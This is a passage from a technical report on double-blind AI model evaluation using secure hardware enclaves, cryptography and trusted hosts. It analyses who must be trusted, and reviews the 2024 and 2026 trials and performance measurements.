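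A commercial cloud is the only one of these that already rents out enclaves as a routine service. Rezabek and colleagues treat the cloud company as a disinterested third party because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own machines than it could gain. This assumption is reasonable for the company as a whole but weaker for an employee who takes a bribe or a government that issues a secret order, and an undetected attack would not harm the company's reputation. The argument also fails when the cloud company owns the model under test, as Google did in the Gemini trial.

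A government laboratory doesn't depend on AI companies for business, but it may have its own reasons to want the weights or a particular result. An AI company from another country would have little defence if the host government changed the law. If the laboratory also designs the test, as UK AISI does, it is the evaluator rather than a neutral host.

A public computing centre that does no evaluations might be more acceptable. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes such plans at CSCS, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, for medical research on patient records. CSCS would supply isolated computers, storage and networks, while each institution ran all its own software, including the system that controls who can log in. The plans require that CSCS be unable to access data in storage or in transit. For an AI evaluation, the centre would also need enclaves to protect the data in memory.

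A non-profit escrow body would receive both sides' secrets, run the test, report the result and delete everything. If the provider paid all the fees, the escrow body would face the same pressure as an embedded evaluator that wants its contract renewed. Splitting the fees equally between the two sides would reduce that pressure, although one large provider might still bring in most of the business. An escrow body without a data centre would also have to rent from a cloud company, which would then have physical possession of the machine, while the non-profit would only launch the enclave.

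The most ambitious option is a facility that the two sides control together. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a "neutral mutually verified data center" for checking agreements between countries. A third country or an international institution would run it, and both sides would inspect its hardware and monitor it continuously. Normally, nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory if it feared an attack. That right would protect secrets but, like the off switch, would also let either side stop a test it expected to go badly.

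The host country could still seize the building, restrict which people and equipment enter, and monitor the signals coming out. Harack and colleagues suggest building several facilities in different countries so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. They think construction could start immediately, but the site would face security problems that have no publicly known robust solutions, and inspection by both sides makes them harder to solve.

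A smaller, domestic version would avoid some of the diplomacy. Harack and colleagues suggest that a regulator could build a facility and let industry and civil society groups verify it. Hurel and colleagues likewise call for a governance framework that involves several kinds of stakeholder, and *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* recommends a pilot facility with limited scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

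### Proving where the machine is

Choosing a trustworthy host only helps if the enclave runs there. An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the chip is, so an escrow body could promise to use a well-guarded cloud data centre but run the test on a machine in its own basement, where it could tamper with the hardware.

Rezabek and colleagues propose to close this gap with a second signed statement, from a trusted platform module (TPM). This is a component, separate from the enclave, that records which software a computer started with. Their "Proof of Cloud" works as follows:

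1. The cloud company issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the enclave hardware and the TPM system each record fingerprints of its software.
3. A program inside the enclave collects a signed statement from each.
4. The person checking them verifies the chip maker's signature on one and the cloud company's certificate for the other, then confirms that the fingerprints match.

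The last comparison is meant to stop a dishonest operator from pairing a valid TPM statement from a rented cloud server with a valid enclave report from the basement. It also means that a thief who steals the chip's signing key still needs a matching statement from the cloud company's hardware. The researchers formally prove that the design works even if the host's software is malicious, and they built a version on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors. The method doesn't work on AMD's enclaves, which don't yet record enough about software that loads after startup.

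Proof of Cloud requires both sides to trust the cloud company too. It can show that a machine belongs to the agreed company, but that does not help an evaluator if the company also owns the model. If someone breaks the link between the two statements, the parties have only the protection of an ordinary enclave.

Harack and colleagues describe another method based on the speed of light. A verifier sends the chip an encrypted challenge and times the reply. If the reply takes one millisecond, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away, since light covers 300 kilometres in that time and the signal travels both ways. This can show that a machine hasn't left the country, but it can't distinguish a guarded data centre from a warehouse across the road.

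### When neither side accepts the other's hardware

The Oxford report covers a harder case than most evaluations, in which rival states want to check each other's AI work and neither trusts machines the other controls. Harack and colleagues aim for what they call verifiable confidential computing. The owner of a data centre could hide its computations from everyone else, but later prove exactly what the data centre had done. They know of no existing system that achieves this, but think two approaches could come close.

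Both rely on cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints of data that the owner hands over now and can match to the data later. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider runs its computations in its own data centre, which both sides have inspected, and the evaluator receives fingerprints of the code, inputs and outputs.
2. The provider sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre, and the evaluator sends its secret tests.
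3. Software in the neutral data centre confirms that the data matches the fingerprints, runs the tests and releases only the results.
4. The facility deletes the data in a way that both sides can check.

In one of the two approaches, the AI chips themselves produce the fingerprints, using enclave features that some of them already have. This could start soon, but both sides would have to trust chips that are too complex to inspect fully without destroying them.

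The other approach uses network equipment that records a fingerprint of all the traffic between machines. The AI chips don't need enclave features, so this approach could work with older hardware. The equipment can be simple enough for both sides to test, or to manufacture together in an older type of chip factory. Harack and colleagues think equipment of this general kind might take only several months to design and deploy, but they don't know how hard or expensive the whole scheme would be at scale. The two approaches could also run side by side, so that a cheat would have to defeat both.

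*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* develops a version of the network approach in which the verifier receives only signed fingerprints of the data centre's records, and later demands that the centre's owner put a random sample of those records into a secure evaluation environment. If 1 per cent of the records were false, checking 300 at random would expose at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. The working paper on the same design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, specifies that confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. A provider would therefore not have to send its weights to another country, but the evaluator would have to send its tests to the provider's site. The design is still only a proposal, and its author invites readers to find flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

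Harack and colleagues warn that their scheme can't by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because a model could use those tools to bring data in or send it out. To test an agent this way, an evaluator would have to put the whole practice network inside the facility.

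## What must the hardware vendor be trusted for?

With an enclave, the provider and the evaluator have to trust the companies that made the host's chips instead of the host itself. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety benchmarks in enclaves, says this works on untrusted cloud computers only "as long as the vendor of the secure hardware is trusted". Both sides can read the software they put into an enclave, but they can't inspect a chip in the same way. The Swiss NCSC's *Technology brief* on confidential computing, the industry's name for enclave technology, notes that users have to assume a component is trustworthy if nobody can prove or verify its security.

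### The vendor's tasks

The vendor's work starts in the factory and continues for as long as the chip is in use:

| What the vendor has to do | What a failure would allow |
|---|---|
| Keep each chip's signing keys secret | Whoever has a key can sign false reports |
| Certify only genuine chips | An ordinary computer can pass as an enclave |
| Write sound firmware | A bug or backdoor exposes both sides' secrets while the reports still look valid |
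| Publish correct fingerprints of that firmware | Checkers accept an altered version |
| Revoke stolen keys quickly | Checkers keep accepting forged reports |
| In many cases, check the reports itself | A false verdict goes unnoticed |

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) says the origin of the keys is the hardest part of the technology to accept. Anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report for any software without having the chip.

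Suppose the provider hosts the test of 1,000 biology questions and gets a certified key from a corrupt employee of the vendor. The provider could then start an ordinary server and use the certified key to sign a report containing the agreed fingerprints and its own public key. The evaluator would find nothing wrong with the report and would encrypt its questions with that public key, so the provider could read them. The employee couldn't do this alone, because the evaluator connects to the host's machine, not the vendor's.

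The firmware is hard to check because vendors keep much of it closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPU enclaves, concludes that the proprietary design, the lack of public specifications and the system's complexity hinder a full check. Processors are also hard to check, and ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) says users have to rely on the vendors' documentation and on researchers who look for flaws. Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, had no profile for this kind of enclave when ANSSI wrote.

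Vendors often check the reports too. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work for Intel and Nvidia, describe how Nvidia's attestation service does this. It gets the correct fingerprints from a second Nvidia service, uses a third to check whether the certificates are still valid, and returns a signed verdict. An evaluator that relies on all three services has only Nvidia's word that the chip is genuine.

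An evaluator can do part of this work itself. Intel offers a program that compares the GPU's report with the expected values locally, but the program still gets those values and the certificates' status from Nvidia. Google Cloud customers who want a checker independent of the host can use Intel's checking service, but if the machine has an Intel processor, Intel is both the checker and the chip's maker.

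*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes supplying a report together with the program that checks it. The checker runs this program in isolation, so a bug in it can't affect the rest of the checker's software. But the vendor would normally write and sign the program, and the design assumes that the chip's statements are true and the vendor's certificates are secure.

The vendor can revoke a stolen key only after it notices the theft, and until then a report signed with that key looks like any other. Nvidia provides the free version of its checking and revocation services for research and development, "AS-IS" and without enterprise support (NVIDIA, 2025). An evaluator that needs dependable revocation should therefore settle the terms of service before the test.

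### Several vendors in one evaluation

A large model usually needs chips from more than one company. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a machine with an Intel processor and several Nvidia GPUs, where anyone checking the enclave needs a signed report from each company's hardware. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a similar system that requires trust in Intel's enclave, Nvidia's enclave, both companies' attestation and standard cryptography. Google Cloud also rents a machine that combines an AMD processor with an Nvidia GPU.

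The cloud company can also be a vendor if it supplies software that runs inside the enclave. ANSSI reports that cloud companies often provide both the firmware that starts a protected virtual machine and a software version of the TPM that records the later startup steps. Some run this virtual TPM outside the enclave. In October 2025, ANSSI found no cloud service that let customers audit the whole startup chain of a protected virtual machine. Biderman and colleagues demonstrated private conversations with a model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but the demonstration required trust in Microsoft because the virtual machine ran closed-source code.

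Each additional vendor usually adds another way for the protection to fail. In the usual design, both the processor and the GPU hold the weights and questions in readable form, so a serious flaw in either can expose them. If the processor, the GPU and the cloud company's software each had an independent 2 per cent chance of containing such a flaw, the chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. The risks are also linked, because the GPU's enclave relies on the processor's to establish trust and manage the flow of data, according to Intel's documentation.

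Requiring a second signature, as Proof of Cloud does, can help against forged reports, but it doesn't prevent a genuine GPU from leaking the data it is processing.

### When fewer parties are enough

ANSSI describes a simplified case in which customers don't have to trust the cloud company, provided that it doesn't collude with the chip's manufacturer. This is the reasoning behind counting the host and the hardware vendor as a colluding set of two. It holds for an enclave that works as designed, but in several situations one party is enough:

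| Situation | Smallest colluding set for either secret |
|---|---|
| The enclave works as designed | Host and one hardware vendor |
| The host obtains a leaked signing key | Host alone |
| The host can exploit a flaw in the trusted computing base | Host alone |
| The host also made the chips | Host alone |
| One government can compel both the host and the vendor | That government alone |

According to ANSSI, keys have leaked before through hardware attacks or weak cryptography. Even an honest vendor cannot protect anyone from such a leak until it learns of it.

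Flaws in the trusted computing base are also common. ANSSI says people have regularly bypassed the protections in the decade since they appeared. Some flaws come from what the attestation report leaves out. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security company Trail of Bits, which identified incomplete measurements as an important source of vulnerabilities. If the measured fingerprint doesn't cover a setting that affects what the software does, the host can alter that setting without changing the fingerprint.

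Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that researchers have also broken enclaves using physical access to the machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a response to one such study, restates that the company's enclaves are not meant to protect against this type of attack. ANSSI notes that cloud companies nevertheless often market enclaves as equal in security to a customer's own machines. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a host with the machine in its own building would need the vendor's help to break into the enclave.

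One company can take on several roles. Google designs the Titan chip that Google Cloud uses as the root of trust for its infrastructure. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial in which Google owned both the model and the cloud. If Google ran a similar trial on AI chips of its own design, it would be the provider, the host and a hardware vendor. Breaking the secrecy of a test would then no longer require two companies to collude.

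A government could have similar power over separate companies. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and the largest Western cloud companies are all American. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable for verifying an international treaty. The same concern could arise in an ordinary evaluation if a foreign institute wanted to keep its questions from the American government.

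### The French and American assessments

ANSSI assesses enclaves against four kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | ANSSI's assessment |
|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Ordinary isolation should be adequate, and an enclave adds a layer of defence |
| A malicious administrator | Enclaves are the only hardware-based protection on the market, but require complete attestation and specially hardened software |
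| Someone with physical access | Outside the vendors' guarantees |
| The manufacturer, its supply chain or someone able to coerce it | Outside the vendors' guarantees |

It recommends using enclaves as an extra defence but not relying on them if the cloud company might be hostile. A customer in that position should choose a company it trusts, or use its own hardware in a guarded building. If active attacks by the host are a concern, the customer should also check every layer of software, including the cloud company's, before releasing any secret. The two sides in an evaluation therefore still need a host they both trust, even if they use an enclave.

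The American draft is more optimistic. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), say that organisations can confidently move sensitive work to the cloud with this technology. Their prototype runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data, in an Intel enclave on Microsoft's cloud. It releases the model's key as follows:

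1. The enclave sends its signed report to Intel's checking service, which returns a signed token.
2. The enclave passes the token to Intel's key broker, a program that compares it with a list of approved values.
3. If everything matches, the broker requests the decryption key from a separate key management system, which applies its own rules.
4. The broker encrypts the key so that only the enclave can read it.

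An evaluation that copied the draft's prototype would depend on Intel to make the chip, check the chip's report and supply the key broker. Knoll, one of the draft's three authors, also works for Intel. The draft says that the prototype is only one possible solution and that naming a product isn't an endorsement.

The draft also says that the key is not exposed outside the enclave "under normal operation", and makes the protection conditional on up-to-date firmware and a verified configuration. It disagrees with ANSSI less than the difference in tone suggests, because ANSSI considers a host that actively attacks the enclave, which is not normal operation. ANSSI's assessment is therefore the better guide when one side of an evaluation hosts the machine. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 13 July 2026, so the final version may differ.

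### Which AI chips have an enclave

Providers use several kinds of AI chip, and not all of them have enclaves. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey by elsiejang1, found that only Nvidia's chips appeared to support confidential computing on the chip itself. A Google representative had confirmed at an industry workshop in October 2025 that Google's TPUs did not yet support it. Google has since announced a TPU that will, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.

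| AI chip | Support for confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | On the chip |
| Nvidia Blackwell | On the chip, with encrypted links between GPUs |
| AMD Instinct | Through the processor's enclave; the GPU has none of its own |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Secure startup and a root of trust, but no on-chip memory encryption |
| Google TPU 8tx | Described as optimised for confidential inference; listed as "coming soon" |
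| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation by Amazon's cloud platform, but no on-chip memory encryption |

"Support" can refer to different kinds of protection. Gloria Z notes that Google's published design for private AI services already mentions enclaves for TPUs. This may mean that the surrounding platform protects the TPUs, which would be consistent with the survey. According to elsiejang1, even Nvidia's H100 protects its memory with access controls and does not encrypt it during use.

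The H100 also falls short of a standard RAND proposed in 2024 for protecting model weights against well-resourced attackers. According to elsiejang1, the standard requires the enclave to resist physical attacks, create and keep the key that encrypts the weights, and run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's response. RAND noted that GPU enclaves did not yet meet the first requirement. The third would also prevent evaluators from exporting activations, which some want to do.

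A provider that normally runs its model on Trainium or TPUs may have to adapt it to Nvidia GPUs for an enclave test. Both sides then need evidence that the adapted version behaves like the one customers use, because different chips and software can produce small numerical differences. The provider may also have to expose its weights to a supplier it would not otherwise depend on.

### What vendors stand to gain

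Some chip makers have a financial interest in the companies whose models might be tested. Amazon and Google, which both design AI chips, have invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to do so. Anthropic is also a major customer, and The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* calls it the most prominent one for Google's Ironwood chips. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* reports that Amazon agreed to a 5-gigawatt data centre deal with Anthropic to train and run Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips.

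A hardware vendor that has invested in the provider benefits if the model scores well, so the evaluator has reason to worry about its test. If the vendor competes with the provider, the provider may also worry about its weights. Google, for instance, develops Gemini, a rival to Claude, but Anthropic already runs its models on Google's chips in its ordinary business. An enclave test there would therefore add little to the risk Anthropic already accepts, though it would create a new risk for the evaluator.

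The conflict would be greater if a provider designed the chip. OpenAI, for example, has announced a deal with Broadcom to add custom chips to its supply from 2026. If such a chip had an enclave and OpenAI controlled the signing keys, an evaluator would have to rely on OpenAI's own certification that it couldn't read the evaluator's questions. Having another company create and certify the keys would help prevent forged reports, but not a backdoor in the chip's design.

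Chip makers seem unlikely to forge an attestation report deliberately. They sell enclaves to banks, hospitals and governments, and would lose far more if someone exposed the forgery than they could gain from one benchmark score. But a vendor also decides how soon to disclose a flaw, how much of its design to publish and whether to revoke keys that many paying customers depend on. These less obvious decisions are a more realistic concern, because a delay in disclosing a flaw or revoking keys could help a dishonest host even if nobody at the vendor intended it.

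Vendors' comparisons of each other's security should also be read with caution. Intel (2026) says that AMD reported 77 per cent more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025. The difference could mean that AMD's firmware is less secure, that researchers examined it more closely, or that AMD reported a larger share of what they found.

### Can the vendor be left out?

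One option is to make the vendor easier to check. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) asks whether organisations could keep the security features of Intel's and AMD's chips while partly separating the root of trust from those companies. Gloria Z points to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security chips, and says that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. She also suggests requiring keys from several parties, or deriving a chip's identity from tiny physical differences from manufacturing so that the vendor doesn't have to supply a key.

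Secure multi-party computation, the slow alternative to a shared host, further reduces the trust required in the hardware vendor. Neither side relies on an enclave, so a chip maker is a threat only if it can access data on its customers' ordinary computers.

The basic technique is to split every secret number into random-looking shares. Suppose the provider has a weight w and the evaluator has an input x. Each splits its number into two shares that add up to it and sends one share to the other side. Adding two secret numbers is easy, because each side adds the shares it holds. Multiplying them takes more work. In a standard method, the two sides first prepare shares of three further secret numbers, a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = a × b. They then reveal only the differences

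d = w − a and e = x − b.

Because a and b are random, d and e reveal nothing about w and x. The two sides can now use their shares to compute

w × x = c + d × b + e × a + d × e.

For example, let w = 6 and x = 7, with a = 4, b = 9 and c = 36. Then d = 2 and e = −2, and the formula gives 36 + 18 − 8 − 4 = 42, which is w × x. Real systems do this arithmetic within a fixed range of whole numbers so that the shares reveal nothing about the secret. A language model needs billions of multiplications for each token, plus other operations that are harder to do on shares, so the two machines must exchange a lot of data.

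TRUCE, the platform that Rajore and colleagues built in 2024, includes this method as one of five ways to test a model:

| Setting | Who computes | What the parties rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model over an API | Provider | The provider not training on the questions |
| Open-weight model | Evaluator | The evaluator running the test correctly |
| Trusted third party | Third party, in the clear | The third party protecting both secrets |
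| Enclave | Host, without seeing the data | The hardware |
| Multi-party computation | Provider and evaluator together | Cryptography and, in the fastest versions, both sides following the protocol |

To compare the last three, Rajore and colleagues measured four models on Nvidia H100 GPUs. The times are seconds per sample, and the traffic is for the whole test set:

| Model and number of samples | In the clear | Enclave | Multi-party computation | Traffic with multi-party computation |
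|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, text (1,821) | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata, Hindi text (5,010) | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | 75,711 GB |
| Llama-2-7B, text (5,153) | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | About 199,000 GB |
| VGG16, images (10,000) | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | 3,167 GB |

Across the four models, the enclave increased computing time by about 1 per cent (Llama-2-7B) to 18 per cent (BERT-Base), whereas multi-party computation took about 230 to 1,460 times as long as computing in the clear. These figures are averages over only ten samples, each of 100 tokens for the language models, so they are weak evidence about long agent tasks.

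The network probably caused much of the delay. The two machines were connected at 24 gigabits (3 gigabytes) per second, so sending the 39 GB needed for each Llama question would take about 13 seconds, close to the measured time. A faster connection might therefore help more than faster GPUs. Rajore and colleagues also expected the methods to need less traffic over time, but these results are from 2024 and for a model that is now old and small. In June 2026, Gloria Z still found that researchers generally considered enclaves more practical for private use of a model than fully homomorphic encryption, a different technique that computes directly on encrypted data.

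Multi-party computation requires the provider to reveal its model's architecture, which many providers would not want to do. Versions that don't rely on both sides following the protocol need more computation. The method also doesn't prove that the weights the provider entered are those of the model it sells.

A zero-knowledge proof can help with correct execution. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. An evaluation could use one like this:

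1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights.
2. The evaluator sends a question.
3. The provider returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
4. The evaluator checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Proving which model produced each output prevents the provider from using different weights for different questions, and the evaluator doesn't have to trust a chip maker's signature. But the provider can read the questions, so the proof doesn't replace an enclave in a double-blind evaluation. Gloria Z says that the proof slows the computation by several orders of magnitude. Even a thousandfold slowdown would stretch a 16-second answer to almost four and a half hours, and 1,000 answers in a row would take about six months.

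Rajore and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to show that the evaluator tested the model on the same benchmark an auditor checked. The auditor could check the quality of a secret benchmark by picking 100 questions at random. If fewer than 95 per cent of the benchmark's questions were good, the chance that all 100 would pass is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. To rule out showing the auditor a good benchmark and using a bad one in the test, the evaluator would commit to the whole benchmark beforehand and later prove that the test used the same questions. Software in an enclave could instead compare the questions with the commitment. This would take much less computation, but the result would again depend on trusting the hardware vendor.

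## What have trials of enclave evaluation shown?

OpenMined, the non-profit behind PySyft, has twice helped other organisations try enclave evaluation. The 2024 trial used a model and a test that were already public. The 2026 trial used a closed Google model and unreleased questions, but Google also owned the cloud and verified the enclave's signed report. Pour Demain has measured how much an enclave slows down the tools that evaluators use to look inside a large model.

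### The 2024 trial

OpenMined ran the first trial with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an openly available OpenAI model from 2019, in place of its own closed models. AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of its confidential tests. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

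Anthropic and AISI each set up a small group of servers to hold its own asset and a mock version of that asset. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a machine with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. The organisations had to change their firewall rules to connect the three sites. A researcher submitted the evaluation code with rules on its inputs, its outputs and how it could run, and both organisations signed it.

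Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 per cent. Participants said that the process showed them too much technical detail and that they would have liked something like the padlock icon in a web browser. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) puts the run at under two hours, a figure that may include more than the computing.

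The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on a piece of code and have an enclave enforce the agreement. It couldn't show whether either would trust an enclave with a real secret, because anyone could already download both assets. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, and Beers and Toner note that Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code. A real evaluation might need to hide both. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the trial gave the organisation useful feedback but did not reach the central milestone of protecting two organisations' confidential assets.

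The host, Microsoft, was independent, however, because it owned neither the model nor the test. Microsoft also ran one of the two services that checked the enclave's reports, and Nvidia ran the other. If the model and test had been secret, Microsoft could therefore have read them on its own by approving a false report about the processor.

### The 2026 trial

For the second trial, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its lighter closed models. AVERI tested it first, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested it with a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

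AILuminate's first version has 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons (2026) keeps some prompts in reserve so that it can rotate them, but still expects the benchmark to degrade over time. AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had processed, covering weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The companies that wrote these prompts had accepted strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within its working groups. The prompts were therefore a real secret, but if they had leaked, MLCommons would have lost only part of a stock that it can replenish.

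The enclave was a single virtual machine on Google Cloud, with an Intel processor and one H100 with 80 GB of memory. Google's own server software ran Gemini inside it, and PySyft managed the approvals. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff then marked outside the enclave. But in the general design, the enclave sends the evaluator only summary figures.

If the whole model ran on the GPU, its weights took up less than 80 GB. The published hardware details therefore give outsiders a likely upper limit on the size of a closed model. McCann-Sayles and Verma say this kind of information can be highly sensitive. To hide a model's size, a provider would have to use a larger machine than necessary or leave the machine type out of the report.

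Trask and colleagues report that the evaluations ran but give no scores, number of prompts or running time, so readers can't tell how Gemini performed or whether it would have scored differently over an API. They say the enclave adds less than 5 per cent to the computing, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the trial. All 30 authors belong to organisations that took part, and half of them list Google as an affiliation.

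Isaac and colleagues call this the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The claim is limited to such models because MedPerf, MLCommons' medical platform, has also been used with encrypted medical-imaging models in Google's enclave service. It is still a significant first, because a leading AI company put a closed model in an enclave for outsiders to test with questions they were trying to keep from the company.

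### What Google could still have done alone

Isaac and colleagues say in their announcement that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. But Trask and colleagues concede several gaps in the trial, and these gaps make the claim depend partly on Google's honesty.

One gap was that AVERI couldn't inspect part of Gemini's inference code. That part could have contained an instruction to copy the prompts, though it would also have needed a way to send them out. Google's server software exchanged data through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it didn't need a network connection to answer prompts. But the paper does not describe what would have stopped the software from opening one. If the software could have done so, Google alone could have broken the secrecy of the test.

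The enclave's operating system posed a similar problem, because only Google can rebuild a given version exactly. Google could have added a hidden function to the version used in the trial, but that version would have had its own fingerprint, which Google would have had to publish as genuine. This would have been riskier than hiding something in Gemini's code, because other customers and researchers can examine what Google publishes.

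Google's control over verification mattered most. Under the protocol, each side should check the chip's report for itself, but in the trial Google's services verified the report and signed the result. Google could therefore have started an ordinary virtual machine, approved it as an enclave and received AVERI's prompts encrypted with a key that Google held. It would not have needed a flaw in the chip or help from Intel. The trial also used Nvidia's attestation software, but confirming that the GPU is genuine doesn't protect prompts that Google can read on the processor. The reliance on Google's verification may be the easiest gap to close, since Google Cloud customers can already have Intel check the report.

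Finally, Google owned the building and the machine. Even if the evaluators had inspected all the code and checked the report themselves, they would still have had to trust Google not to tamper with the hardware, because memory encryption does not reliably withstand such tampering.

| Fact about the trial | Who could have read the prompts | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| AVERI couldn't inspect all of Gemini's code | Google alone, if that code had a way to send data out | Rewriting the code with open operations, or blocking every exit |
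| Only Google could rebuild the operating system exactly | Google alone, by presenting an altered version as genuine | A build that outsiders can reproduce |
| Google's services verified the report | Google alone, by approving an unprotected machine | Verification by the evaluator or another party |
| Google owned the machine | Google with Intel or Nvidia; Google alone if it could break the chip's protection | An independent host |

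The uninspected code, the build and the verification could each have let Google act alone, so all three need fixing before a breach would require at least two parties to collude. Moving the enclave to an independent host would not raise that minimum, because the host and a chip maker could still read the prompts together. But Google would then need two accomplices to get the prompts instead of one.

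MLCommons also had to trust AVERI not to leak its prompts, which AVERI could read. The Singapore institute avoided this by using its own prompts, but it still faced the risk that the US government could compel Google and the chip makers. Isaac and colleagues say that double-blind evaluations let independent organisations test models without compromising data sovereignty. This trial doesn't support that claim for a foreign government that wants to keep its prompts from the US government.

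The weights were safer than the prompts because the weights stayed on Google's machines. Stealing them would have required help from Google, a flaw in the software, or a way to get them out through code that Google had approved.

Correct execution depended on both Google and AVERI. Google alone could have loaded a different version of Gemini or altered its answers, and AVERI alone could have marked the answers wrongly. AVERI could have tested for a different version by sending some ordinary prompts to both the enclave and the public API and comparing the answers statistically, which would not have exposed any secret prompts. Trask and colleagues do not describe such a check.

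Google alone could have broken the test's secrecy in the trial, as it could over an ordinary API, so the trial protected the test no better when judged only by the smallest colluding set. Over an API, however, Google receives readable prompts in normal operation, and a careless employee could add them to a training set. In the trial, someone at Google would have had to hide a leak in the code, alter the operating system or approve a false enclave. The trial is therefore good evidence that an enclave can prevent accidental contamination, but weak evidence that it can stop a provider determined to cheat.

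### How much an enclave slows a large model

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* measures how much the enclave mode on the company's B300 GPUs slows Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. NVIDIA tested 14 combinations of prompt length (1,024 or 8,192 tokens) and number of simultaneous requests (4 to 256). The enclave mode reduced the number of tokens produced per second by between 1 and 7.5 per cent, and by 3.9 per cent on average. In the article, NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations reached that.

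The losses averaged 4.9 per cent with the shorter prompts and 2.8 per cent with the longer ones. NVIDIA explains that the enclave adds a delay each time the processor sends work to the GPU, so the effect is greater when the work is sent in small pieces. Attestation usually happens once, at the start, and doesn't slow individual answers. NVIDIA also changed the inference software to reduce the losses, so an evaluator using older software might see larger ones.

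These figures are for ordinary answers. Pour Demain measured how much an enclave slows the work when an evaluator also records a model's activations. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs with vllm-lens, AISI's tool for examining a model's internals. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the enclave slowed this work by 33 to 38 per cent, compared with about 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary inference. In their more detailed results, the slowdown for GLM-5.1 was 33.4 per cent with the tool and 6.7 per cent without it. The 38 per cent seems to come from another, unnamed model.

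The tool slows inference so much because it requires far more communication between the processor and the GPU. The GPU carries out hundreds of operations to generate each token. Normally, the inference software records the sequence once, and the processor then triggers a replay with a single instruction per token. A replay would skip the vllm-lens hooks, which run between these operations, so the software has to turn recording off and send the operations one at a time. In an enclave, encryption also delays communication between the processor and the GPU, so the extra communication slows inference further.

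Results for the unnamed model separate the effect of the hooks from the effect of turning off the recording:

| Setting | Enclave off | Enclave on | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning off the recording caused most of the slowdown. Without any hooks, it raised the time added by the enclave from 0.049 to 0.525 seconds. Adding the hooks raised that time to 0.601 seconds.

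The percentages also understate the total slowdown from white-box access in an enclave, because they compare the tool inside an enclave with the same tool outside one. Running the tool in an enclave takes 2.168 seconds, almost five times the 0.445 seconds that ordinary inference takes on an unprotected machine. Most of that increase would occur without an enclave.

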